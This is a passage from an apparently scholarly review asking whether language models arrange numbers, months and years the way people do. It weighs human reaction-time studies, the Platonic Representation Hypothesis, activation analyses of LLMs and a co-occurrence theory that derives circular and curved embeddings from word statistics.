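Small numbers are on the left of a ruler, but a clock face has 1 to 5 on the right and 7 to 11 on the left. Bächtold, Baumüller and Brugger (1998), in *Stimulus-response compatibility in representational space*, used this difference to test how firmly people attach numbers to a side. They showed people the numbers 1 to 11 in the middle of a screen. People who thought of the numbers as distances on a ruler responded faster with the left hand to those below 6 and with the right hand to those above 6. The pattern reversed for people who thought of them as hours on a clock.

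Looking at a clock beforehand is not enough to produce this reversal. In later experiments, people studied a clock face and tried to keep it in mind while they judged whether numbers were odd or even, or above or below 6, but they still showed the ordinary left-to-right effect. When they also had to ignore the numbers at 3, 6, 9 and 12, they showed no reliable effect in either direction. The reversal returned when people had to report which side of the clock a number was on. This result is weaker support than it seems, because in half the trials people pressed the left key for numbers on the left of the clock, which is easy for reasons that have little to do with number.

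A clockwise year creates the same conflict for months. With December at the top, February, March and May are on the right, and August, September and October are on the left. Malyshevskaya and colleagues used these as their early and late months, so a left-to-right line and a clockwise circle predict opposite results in their experiment. If some participants pictured a line and others a circle, the two tendencies would partly cancel out. Malyshevskaya and colleagues suggest that circular layouts may have obscured a linear one. This is plausible, but they did not record which layout each participant used, and circular layouts don't explain the weak results for weekdays, which people seldom see on a dial.

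### Reciting the months or picturing them

People might picture the year without using that picture to work anything out. Friedman (1984), in *Analog and semantic models of judgments about the months of the year*, tried to find out whether they use it by giving 12 students two month names in turn and asking whether the second was closer to the first going forward or backward in time. From April, for instance, November is seven months forward but only five back.

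People could do this in several ways, each predicting a different pattern of response times. People who recite the months forward should take longer with each step, then give up after five and answer "backward", so all the backward answers should be equally slow. For people who subtract month numbers, response times should depend on the size of the difference and of the smaller number. People who consult something like a circular diagram should find the task hardest when the second month is nearly opposite the first, in either direction.

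The results best matched the diagram. Response times changed little up to a separation of about three months, then rose by roughly 600 to 950 milliseconds between three months and five, with similar curves forward and backward. Response times correlated at 0.77 with distance from the opposite point on the cycle and at 0.49 with the two subtraction measures combined. Once Friedman had taken the cycle into account, subtraction explained almost nothing more. The same students produced similar curves for 12 buildings around their campus square, a task for which a spatial image is the obvious method. A second experiment with weekdays and spoken answers also found the longest delays near the halfway point.

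Students were quicker than the curve predicts when the second month came one or two months after the first. Friedman attributes this to the memorised list, which supplies "May, June" almost automatically after "April". An experiment he published a year earlier separates the two methods more directly. *Mental Comparisons of Relative Positions with the Months of the Year* (Gelinas, 1989) describes its two kinds of task. In one, people chose which of two adjacent months came exactly two or four steps after a third. In the other, they chose which of two more widely spaced months came first when moving forward or backward from a third. Response times depended much more on distance and direction when people counted exact steps. Friedman concluded that people recite the list to find exact distances and consult an image to judge which month is nearer.

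Franklin, Jonides and Smith (2009) also found signs that people recite or scan the months. When people judged whether months within a single calendar year were in order, they were faster if the months were close together, the opposite of the usual distance effect. The usual effect returned when the months spanned the boundary between December and January.

The evidence for an image is weaker than the evidence for a list. Gelinas points out that Friedman never specified how small the effects of distance and direction had to be to indicate an image. Similar delays for months and buildings don't prove that people used images for both, since people could solve the task by coding the second month as "near" or "far" in words. The students' own reports are also inconclusive. On a seven-point scale of how much they used each method, they rated picturing the months 4.2 and using month numbers 4.1,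 but rated picturing the buildings 6.9.

Language can also affect how people reason about the calendar. Chinese months are named by number, and Chinese students seem to use arithmetic to reason about them. For the *jieqi*, the 24 named divisions of the traditional solar year, students' delays in answering suggest that they recite the names instead.

Gelinas also tested whether the months keep the same arrangement across tasks. French-speaking participants chose which of two months came earlier or later in the year, and in a separate experiment rated how dissimilar pairs of months were. Gelinas used the responses to draw a map for each task, with similar months close together, and the maps differed considerably.

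People don't share a single layout of the year that can be compared with a language model's. A ring of months would match what most Norwegians reported, and a line with January and December at opposite ends would match the Dutch key presses. If either counts as a success, the human evidence has predicted very little. It would be more useful to predict how the arrangement changes with the question. December and January should be close together when a model works out whether November is nearer to February or to July, and further apart when it decides which of two months comes earlier in the calendar year. If a model's ring stays the same for both questions, the calendar explains it better than human habits do.

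## The view that models and minds arrive at the same structure

According to the shared-structure view, a person and a language model that both learn the calendar and the order of the numbers could arrange both in similar ways, even if the model learned nothing about human habits of mind. The strongest form of the view concerns only the relations among concepts. A model may store the numbers anywhere in its activation space, as long as they are arranged relative to one another as they are in people.

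The view is easiest to test by comparing learners with different experience. If networks trained only on pictures and networks trained only on text arrange concepts in the same way, a quirk of either kind of network is unlikely to explain the similarity.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) stated the best-known general version of this view in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, text and images are like different shadows of the same events, and a network that learns enough from either should recover much of the structure of those events.

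They give three reasons to expect this. Few representations work well for many tasks, so networks that have to do more tasks have fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which should stop large networks from using their extra capacity on complicated, idiosyncratic ones. The first reason applies equally to brains, which also have to pick out the structure in what they receive.

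There is also a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Suppose a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best solution gives each observation a vector such that

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

The fraction compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose every event produces exactly one image and one description, and no two events share an image or a description. Images would then occur together as often as their descriptions do, so networks trained on images and on text would arrive at the same inner products.

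For colour, models and minds come fairly close to arriving at the same structure. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement from how often colours occurred near each other in photographs, and another from language models trained on text. Both roughly matched the arrangement that colour scientists use to describe human perception. The match with photographs can't come from the way people talk about colour.

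Most text records events much less fully than the argument assumes. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture shows "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example Huh and colleagues themselves give. They found that language and vision networks agreed more when captions were more detailed, as the argument predicts. They also concede that researchers often try to build human-like systems, which could produce some convergence whatever the world is like.

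### Sharing neighbours without sharing distances

Whether networks are converging depends on how one compares them. Huh and colleagues mainly compared nearest neighbours. Using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, they found the items each network placed closest to a given one and counted how many of those neighbours two networks shared. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, followed the same procedure with ten neighbours and 1,024 picture-caption pairs. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with those settings, so 0.16 is well above chance but far from full agreement.

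Measures that compare all the distances at once have a worse problem. Gröger and colleagues show that these measures rate unrelated vectors as similar when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few samples, and larger networks have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each produce 900 comparisons, and the best of them can be high by chance. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which picture went with which caption, repeated the analysis many times, and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced.

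Across 204 pairs of networks, the correction reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

If that is right, general convergence gives little reason to expect language models to compress numbers. Each digit from 1 to 9 has the same two nearest neighbours on an evenly spaced line as on a logarithmic one, except that 1 and 4 tie as the second-nearest neighbour of 2 on the logarithmic line. Two networks could therefore match on nearest neighbours but differ on whether 8 and 9 are closer together than 1 and 2. The firmest prediction from the human evidence is that 8 and 9 are closer.

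The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the trend in overall similarity may disappear because of how one corrects for choosing the best layers, so networks may be converging on distances after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near or distant items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to. The argument about numbers needs only a more modest reading, set out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), that networks may come to share a statistical model of whatever produced their data.

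The hypothesis needs a further step, from networks that agree with each other to networks that agree with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives predictions from it, such as that larger models, and models trained on both text and images, should match brain data better. Numbers allow a more specific test, because psychologists already know which pairs of numbers people find hard to compare.

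### Do models find 8 and 9 hard to tell apart?

A language model does the same amount of computation to compare 8 with 9 as to compare 1 with 2, so it has no useful reaction time. *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to look for the distance, size and ratio effects in such models, and it used cosine similarity in place of reaction time. Shah and colleagues assumed that the more similar two numbers' vectors are, the harder the numbers are to tell apart. They tested six small models, including BERT and GPT-2, on the numbers 1 to 9 written as digits and as words.

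Similarity fell as the distance between two numbers grew, and a straight line accounted for 95% of the variation on average. A curve based on the ratio of the two numbers accounted for 79%. The fit for the size effect accounted for 84% with digits, but only 52–60% with words.

These figures overstate how human-like the models are. For the distance effect, Shah and colleagues averaged the similarities at each distance before fitting a line, and a line usually fits eight averages better than the 36 comparisons they summarize.

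The size effect has a more serious problem. It concerns pairs that are the same distance apart, but Shah and colleagues averaged all pairs with the same smaller number. When the smaller number is 1, the pairs run from 1 and 2 up to 1 and 9. When it is 8, the only pair is 8 and 9. If the smaller number is $m$, the average distance is

$$\frac{10-m}{2}$$

which falls steadily from 4.5 to 1. Since similarity fell with distance in nearly a straight line, an evenly spaced line of numbers would show an almost perfect size effect on this measure, with no compression at all.

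Shah and colleagues also looked for the line directly, by finding the positions along one dimension that best fitted the similarities. These positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with a logarithmic line. Even an evenly spaced line would have scored about 0.95, so the models' lines must often have been badly distorted. GPT-2 with digits did best, at 0.83. But when GPT-2's results were averaged over digits and words, 9 was very far from 8, where a compressed line has its narrowest gap. Versions of the six models with about three times as many parameters scored slightly lower on all four measures, although the convergence hypothesis predicts that larger models will do better.

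Image-recognition networks are a better test of shared structure than language models, because they don't learn from sentences about numbers. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* reports distance and ratio effects in the representations of ResNet-50. It also describes an earlier study that found strong distance, size and ratio effects in VGG19. If these results hold up, a learner can acquire a human-like ordering of quantities without language. However, as with the language models, the effects are in the representations and not in response times.

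### Spacing beyond 9

Even and logarithmic spacing are easier to tell apart over a wider range of numbers. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh and colleagues used numbers clustered around successive powers of ten. Each prompt repeated a few random numbers in the form "57=57" and ended with a new number and an equals sign, so the correct continuation was that number again. They projected the activation at the final equals sign onto the first principal component and measured the gaps between clusters.

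They summarised the spacing with β, the ratio of each gap to the one before. When β is 1, the powers of ten are equally spaced, as on a logarithmic scale. A linear scale would give a β of 10, and a β below 1 means that numbers are more compressed than on a logarithmic scale. As a control, they used strings of random letters of the same length as the numbers. "Order" in the table is a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect order.

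| Model | Order, numbers | β, numbers | Order, letters | β, letters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Five of the six models kept the numbers nearly in order, and in all six the spacing was much closer to logarithmic than to even. Numbers also fitted a single line better than letters did, with the first component accounting for 31–60% of the variation in numbers and 16–24% in letters. But in Pythia, strings of random letters, which have length but no numerical size, showed almost the same order and compression as numbers. Numbers near 1,000 are longer than numbers near 100, so some of the compression may come from length.

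The estimate of β also depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used a technique that fits the line to the known values of the numbers, β was above 1 in every model and reached about 15 in Mistral. They argue that this technique distorts the spacing because it pulls the points towards the values it is fitted to. That seems right, but the first principal component isn't neutral either. It discards 40% or more of the variation, and they reported the layer where it discarded least.

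### One arrangement for many tasks

Hu, Niu and Varma asked whether a model keeps the same arrangement of numbers when the task changes. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, they gave four models sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and counting, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" and "The number after two is three". They then compared the arrangements of 1 to 9 from different tasks using Procrustes analysis, which moves, turns and resizes one set of points to fit it over another as closely as possible:

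$$M^2 = \min_{s,R,t}\,\lVert sXR + \mathbf{1}t^\top - Y\rVert^2$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the two sets of points, $s$ is the change of size, $R$ is the rotation and $t$ is the shift. $M^2$ is the mismatch in shape that remains after these adjustments. It averaged about 0.010 between tasks, and rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the number labels.

The gap between real and shuffled numbers is good evidence that a model reuses one arrangement. The low mismatch is weaker evidence by itself, because nine points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions can be turned in so many ways that even the shuffled numbers fitted quite well. The comparison was also between tasks, so it can't show that different models, or models and people, share the arrangement. Hu and colleagues found distance and ratio effects in the models, but in Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training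 on mathematics, the size effect appeared in sentences about one number being greater than another and not in those about one being smaller. Their measure of the size effect resembles that of Shah and colleagues, so it may not isolate compression either.

The tasks occupied largely different parts of the activation space. The directions along which numbers varied most in one task usually accounted for less than 20% of the variation in another, yet simple linear transformations could map most tasks closely onto each other. We would expect this under the shared-structure view if the structure learners share consists of relations.

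Digits and number words also occupied separate regions, which Hu and colleagues describe as contrary to the Platonic hypothesis. The separation is evidence against the idea that "3" and "three" end up as a single representation of the number. But it is a weaker objection to the hypothesis than it first appears, because Huh and colleagues define agreement between networks by the relations among items, and the digits and number words ran nearly parallel.

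### A preregistered test

The most thorough study of spacing is Jon-Paul Cacioli's *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*. Cacioli publicly registered the hypotheses, analyses and pass criteria before collecting any data, which leaves less room for chance results. The study mainly tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two models with 7–8 billion parameters, in versions trained further to follow instructions.

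Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five plain sentences, such as "The number 47 is a quantity", averaged each number's activations across the sentences, and measured the distances between all 325 pairs. The same procedure covered 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 lengths, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Three formulas competed to predict the distances:

$$|n_1-n_2| \qquad |\ln n_1-\ln n_2| \qquad |n_1^{\beta}-n_2^{\beta}|$$

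The first is even spacing and the second is logarithmic. The third covers everything in between. Its β, which is not the β in the gap ratio above, gives roughly logarithmic spacing near 0 and even spacing at 1.

Logarithmic spacing fit the distances better than even spacing in all 16 of the later layers, in both models, for numbers, durations and lengths. The pattern was clearest for numbers in Llama, where logarithmic spacing accounted for 83–88% of the variation in distances and even spacing for 14–32%. The best-fitting β for numbers was about 0.01. Qwen2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, followed the pattern less closely, with logarithmic spacing accounting for up to 54% of the variation in most of the layers tested.

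Ordinary nouns matched to the numbers for frequency showed no such gradient, so it isn't just a separation of common words from rare ones. The gradient was also at least as strong in a version of Llama without the instruction training, so learning to predict text must have been enough to produce it, perhaps because small numbers are so common in text.

This is better evidence for compression than any of the studies of 1 to 9. It is less clear how far it supports a *logarithmic* line, because many curves rise steeply and then flatten. Cacioli notes that the rank correlations in the study would look similar for any smooth compression. For durations in Llama, the in-between formula did better than the logarithm in 9 of the 16 layers. Human reaction times also don't settle whether people have such a line.

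The convergence hypothesis also concerns what happens as models grow. But none of these studies of number examined the internals of a model with more than about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Compressed numbers without human-like comparisons

Cacioli next tested whether the models compare numbers as people do. The main task used 1,500 pairs of expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", because digits would have been too easy. For each model, Cacioli estimated a threshold, the smallest relative difference at which the model reliably picked the larger quantity. In people, this threshold is usually 10–25%.

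Llama's threshold was about 20%, within the human range, although the margin of error ran from 4% to 36%. Mistral's was 53%, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Qwen's was 18%, but its margin of error, from 4% to 153%, was too wide to rule out much. The preregistered hypothesis failed because it required both original models to pass.

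Even Llama's result is less human-like than the threshold suggests. It was right 75% of the time when one quantity was 5% larger than the other, and 89% when it was three times as large. On the standard logarithmic model of comparison, a person with a 20% threshold would be right about 57% of the time for the first kind of pair and almost always for the second. Llama did much better than that on the hard pairs but worse on the easy ones, which looks more like exact conversion with frequent mistakes than an approximate sense of size.

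When asked which of two ordinary numbers was larger, Mistral scored 50%, choosing by the position of the answer. Cacioli suggests that Mistral has the compressed representations but cannot use them to answer. That may be too strong, since both models scored above 97% when comparing digits in another part of the same study, so how the question was asked probably matters.

For durations and lengths, both models performed at chance, with scores between 47% and 50%, even though their activations showed logarithmic spacing there too. The questions mixed units, such as a year against 200 days, so the models may have failed at conversion, and the scores don't establish that they have a compressed scale of time but can't use it. "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike in the activations than different durations in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened,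 but didn't run that version. The separation between units also raises a doubt about the logarithmic spacing, because seconds, minutes and hours are in order of size, and a model that only distinguished the units could look somewhat logarithmic.

In the last experiment, Cacioli trained a probe to find the direction in which activations moved as numbers grew, then pushed activations along that direction while the model compared two quantities. As a comparison, he also pushed them along ten random directions. The preregistered version used digits and failed, partly because the models were already so accurate that there was little room for change. With the harder expressions, pushing at Llama's fifth layer changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a random push. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the effect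 was only 1.2 times that of a random push.

So in Llama, the layer with the clearest number line doesn't seem to be where the comparison happens. In Mistral the contrast was slight, at 2.9 times the random effect in the earlier layer and 2.3 in the later one. The direction itself is also uncertain, because with 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit the data perfectly in many ways. And the later layers might use size in a form that a push along one line doesn't affect. Still, in these models the compressed line is much easier to find than the pattern of difficulty it is supposed to explain in people.

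### Years counted from the present

*The Other Mind* tested whether models compress historical time away from a reference year by asking 12 of them to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, a million ratings per model. The researchers then compared three ways of predicting the ratings. One used the logarithms of the year numbers, another counted how many digits one would have to change to turn one year into the other, and the third used each year's distance from 2025. For two years on the same side of 2025, the third formula is

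$$d(i,j) = \bigl|\ln|2025-i| - \ln|2025-j|\bigr|$$

The scale centred on 2025 predicted the ratings best in six of the twelve models, or six of ten excluding two small Llama models whose ratings none of the formulas could predict. Its margins were mostly modest. For GPT-4o, the scale accounted for 54% of the variation, compared with 45% for the logarithm of the year and 40% for digit changes. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 31%, 28% and 30%.

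*The Other Mind* fixed the reference point at 2025 in advance, so a good fit doesn't establish that the models' scales centre on that year. A separate analysis looked for the period in which each model rated neighbouring years least similar, which should be where its scale is most stretched out. The result was fairly clear for five models, ranging from 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. This is better evidence for a reference point in the recent past. But when GPT-4o rated plain numbers instead of years, the scale centred on 2025 still predicted its ratings slightly better than the logarithm did, so some of the pattern may be unrelated to time.

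The activations show a similar pattern. In several models, the units that responded more to "Year" than to "Number" were least active around a particular year and more active for years further from it in either direction. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5 72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 explained 76% of the variation in this activity for past years. Linear probes also detected the scale centred on 2025, mainly in later layers, while earlier layers represented the year more like an ordinary number.

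*The Other Mind* describes these results as human-like, but the study had no human participants. A reference point near the present also fits poorly with the shared-structure view, because nothing in the passage of time makes 2025 special. People and models may both spread out recent years because both have far more information about them, in which case the similarity comes from an uneven record of history. Three text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors, also placed distant years close together, and the scale centred on 2025 gave the best fit in two of them. Years in the far future were especially alike, which the researchers suggest is probably because people write so little about them.

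## The view that word statistics are enough

Models may organize concepts as they do because of patterns in text, and the uneven record of history is one example. The two patterns that matter most are how often each word appears and how often pairs of words appear near each other compared with chance. If these are enough, a model can represent numbers on a compressed scale and months in a ring without any sense of quantity or experience of winter. The same patterns may also explain part of the link people make between number and space.

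### Common words on the left

Smaller numbers are more common. Among the number words from "one" to "nine", the correlation between size and the logarithm of frequency is −0.98. So in any experiment where people respond to small numbers faster with the left hand, they also respond to common numbers faster with that hand.

Hutchinson and Louwerse ran three experiments to test whether word frequency could explain the SNARC effect. In the first, 57 students judged whether number words were odd or even. Size and frequency predicted the difference in response time between the hands about equally well, which was inevitable because the two are so highly correlated. Neither effect was strong. The paper reports a p-value of 0.04 for each, but the published test statistics correspond to about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test. The effects were clearer in a second analysis that used mean instead of median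 response times.

To separate frequency from size, Hutchinson and Louwerse showed number words in pairs and looked up how often the second word follows the first in a huge collection of web text. These counts barely correlated with the size of the second number. Students still responded faster to the second word of a common pair, and the pair's frequency affected left-hand and right-hand responses differently.

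The second experiment used digits and included 0, which is smaller than 1 but rarer. This weakened the correlation between size and frequency to −0.60, but the two still predicted the difference between the hands almost equally well. Response times for 0 and 1 differed, which Hutchinson and Louwerse treat as evidence for frequency, since both numbers are small. This seems like weak evidence, because people may just find it harder to say whether 0 is even.

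The third experiment used no numbers. Students judged whether words named something animate. They responded faster to common words with the left hand and to rare words with the right. Of the three experiments, this one gives the best evidence that frequency matters, because the task gave people no reason to think about quantity.

The reason common words should go with the left is less obvious. Hutchinson and Louwerse point out that the more common member of a pair tends to come first, and that common number words usually precede rarer ones in text. On this account, common words go with the left because readers of English start there. They concede that they can't separate the effects of word statistics and reading direction, and ask whether people who read from right to left would respond faster to common words with the right hand.

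Word frequency can't be the whole explanation. People who had just memorised a list of fruit and vegetables linked the early items with the left, even though the experimenters had chosen the order. The SNARC effect is also much weaker in Iran than in Germany, even though small numbers are more common than large ones in many languages.

*A Linguistic Remark on SNARC* (Hutchinson, Johnson and Louwerse, 2011) summarises Louwerse's more general theory that language already encodes many of the relations people perceive with their bodies. For example, writers generally name the higher thing first, so "flower" comes before "stem" more often than after it. People also respond faster when "flower" appears above "stem" on a screen, perhaps because they are picturing the plant. But Louwerse found that the frequency of each word order predicted response times better than ratings of the spatial arrangement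 did, and that this frequency still had an effect when the words were side by side. He concludes that people rely mainly on word patterns for quick judgements and on perceptual simulation for deeper ones. If he is right, a language model could learn bodily relations indirectly, from word order.

### From counts to coordinates

Frequencies alone can't put the months in a ring. That takes co-occurrence, and Karkada and colleagues show how the ring follows from it.

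They began by counting. In 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, they recorded how often each pair of words from a vocabulary of 25,000 appeared within 16 words of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. They then compared each count with what chance would produce:

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The association $M_{ij}$ is zero for words that occur together as often as chance predicts, about 0.67 for words that do so twice as often, and about −0.67 for words that do so half as often. The logarithm on the right also appears in Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence, so the two views share much of their mathematics.

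Embedding algorithms such as word2vec adjust words' vectors until the inner product of any two is close to the association between the words. In earlier work, Karkada and other colleagues showed that the resulting vectors can be derived from the table of these associations, which breaks down into patterns called eigenvectors, each with a strength called an eigenvalue. The strongest patterns become the first principal components, and a word's coordinate on each component is its value in that pattern multiplied by the square root of the pattern's strength.

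The argument also relies on translation symmetry, which means that the association between two months depends only on the time between them. For example, March and May should be as closely associated as September and November. If this holds all the way round the year, each row of the months' table is the row above it shifted by one place. The patterns in such a table are always sine and cosine waves, whatever numbers it contains, because shifting every month by one leaves the table unchanged and waves keep their form when shifted.

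### Four seasons

Four seasons are enough to see this happen. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the table is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.4&0.2&0.4\\0.4&1&0.4&0.2\\0.2&0.4&1&0.4\\0.4&0.2&0.4&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Take the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer. Multiplying it by the first row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The second row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the third gives 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and the fourth gives 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.8, so this is one of the table's components and its strength is 0.8. There are four in all:

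| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Strength |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

The first pattern gives every season the same value, so centring the points, which researchers do before they compute principal components, removes it. That leaves the two patterns of strength 0.8, a cosine and a sine that each complete one wave a year. Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying by $\sqrt{0.8}$ puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), evenly spaced round a circle.

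The last pattern adds a third dimension, in which winter and summer sit 0.32 above the middle and spring and autumn sit 0.32 below, so the ring bends like a saddle. Three-dimensional plots of the months bend the same way, and researchers compare them to Pringles crisps.

Symmetry guarantees the waves, but the circle comes first only if association falls as the seasons get further apart. If neighbouring seasons had an association of 0.1 and opposite ones 0.5, the alternating pattern would have a strength of 1.3 and the circular pair only 0.5. The main division in the plot would then separate winter and summer from spring and autumn.

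In Wikipedia it does fall, roughly exponentially, and the twelve months work just like the four seasons. Month $m$ has the coordinates

$$\left(r_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; r_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; r_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; r_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\dots\right)$$

with each radius smaller than the one before. The first two coordinates are the ring, and the later ones are faster, fainter waves that bend it.

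### Why years make a rippled curve

Years don't wrap round, so their table has edges. Karkada and colleagues solved this case too, again assuming that association fades exponentially. The components are still sines and cosines, but their wavelengths no longer fit a whole number of times into the period. When association fades slowly, the first component is roughly half a wave, rising from the earliest year to the latest. The second is highest or lowest in the middle and has about the same value at both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open arch, and the later components add ripples. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted curves closely matched those from embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020.

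The waves also explain why linear probes can recover a year. A weighted sum of enough sines with different wavelengths closely approximates a straight line, so a probe can estimate the year by combining the components, and each added wave makes the estimate more accurate. A linear probe should therefore succeed on a curve of this kind, even if the model doesn't store the years along a straight line.

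### Removing the months from each other's company

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring comes from phrases like "between March and April" by setting every association between two months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from the altered table. The months still formed a ring in the right order, and their inner products came close to the erased associations.

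The explanation lies in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each seasonal word $i$ a peak time of year $t_i$:

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\bigl[1+g(t-t_i)\bigr]$$

The function $g$ is largest at the word's peak and decreases on either side. If the season is the only thing connecting two such words, their association depends only on the gap between their peaks, so translation symmetry follows from the model without a separate assumption. Every seasonal word in the vocabulary strengthens the yearly pattern, while only 144 of the table's 625 million entries are erased. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, an embedding can't reproduce every entry, so it keeps the large patterns and fills in the erased entries to match them. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could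 reproduce the erasures too.

Karkada and colleagues also worked with much smaller tables, containing only the months and a few helper words, and again erased the associations among the months. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the ring, but the non-seasonal number words from "one" to "seventeen" left the months out of order. When the helpers came from a list of the 100 most seasonal words, the error shrank roughly with the square root of the number of helpers, and faster than with random words. These words could be expected to help, because the researchers chose them by how strongly their embeddings lined up with those of particular months. The failure of the number words is more informative because it shows that adding arbitrary words isn't always enough.

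The deletion test supports the version of the word-statistics view in which the ring comes from seasonal patterns in how thousands of words are used. But the test used embeddings computed from an edited table, so it doesn't establish that a language model would form the ring if its training text never mentioned two months together.

### Chords and stars

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (October 2026), Storan, Tolias and Miolane extended the result to other kinds of symmetry. A symmetry here is any way of exchanging the words in a family that leaves all their associations the same, such as moving every month forward by one. They prove that the set of symmetries determines which wave-like patterns the embeddings can contain, and the text determines only how strong each pattern is.

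Their first new case is music. In Bach's 371 chorales, one can move every chord up by the same interval, or turn the chords upside down, which exchanges major and minor. Averaging the associations of the 24 major and minor chords over these changes preserved 82% of the variation in those associations, and none of 2,000 random relabellings preserved nearly as much. The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor, ordered by the circle of fifths. The embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98.

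The second case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. The theory predicts a sphere if the association between two stars depends only on the angle between them. It also predicts finer patterns called spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle. Storan and colleagues found the predicted sequence of patterns in five of seven models. In the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, the points matched the stars' real positions with an average cosine of 0.92, against 0.12 for shuffled names.

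They then looked for the same sphere in text. Embeddings from four old stargazing guides, about 131,000 words in total, gave a cosine of 0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled names. They had chosen those four from 24 astronomy books because the associations in them followed the sky, so the match is partly a result of the choice, though only about one book would have met that criterion by chance. A Wikipedia extract 130 times as long showed no trace of the sky, because it mostly uses the same words in other senses. The stars' positions don't change with the text, so finding the sphere depends on having text whose associations follow the sky.

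Storan and colleagues caution that most families of words probably have no such symmetry. They chose months, chords and stars because these do.

### Why numbers bunch together

Translation symmetry has an awkward consequence for numbers. If inner products reproduce the associations, the squared distance between two words is

$$\|w_i-w_j\|^2 = 2\,C(0)-2\,C(|i-j|)$$

where $C(d)$ is the association between items $d$ steps apart. The distance depends only on the number of steps, so 1 and 2 would be exactly as far apart as 8 and 9. Karkada and colleagues mention number lines among the sequences their theory covers, but the compression that researchers have measured in language models means that numbers must break the symmetry. So must years, if distant ones sit closer together than recent ones.

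The mathematics could still apply if the association between two numbers depended on their ratio, so that 2 and 4 were as closely linked as 4 and 8. The same derivation would then place numbers along a logarithmic line, with 2, 4 and 8 evenly spaced. The argument therefore depends on whether people write about numbers in that way.

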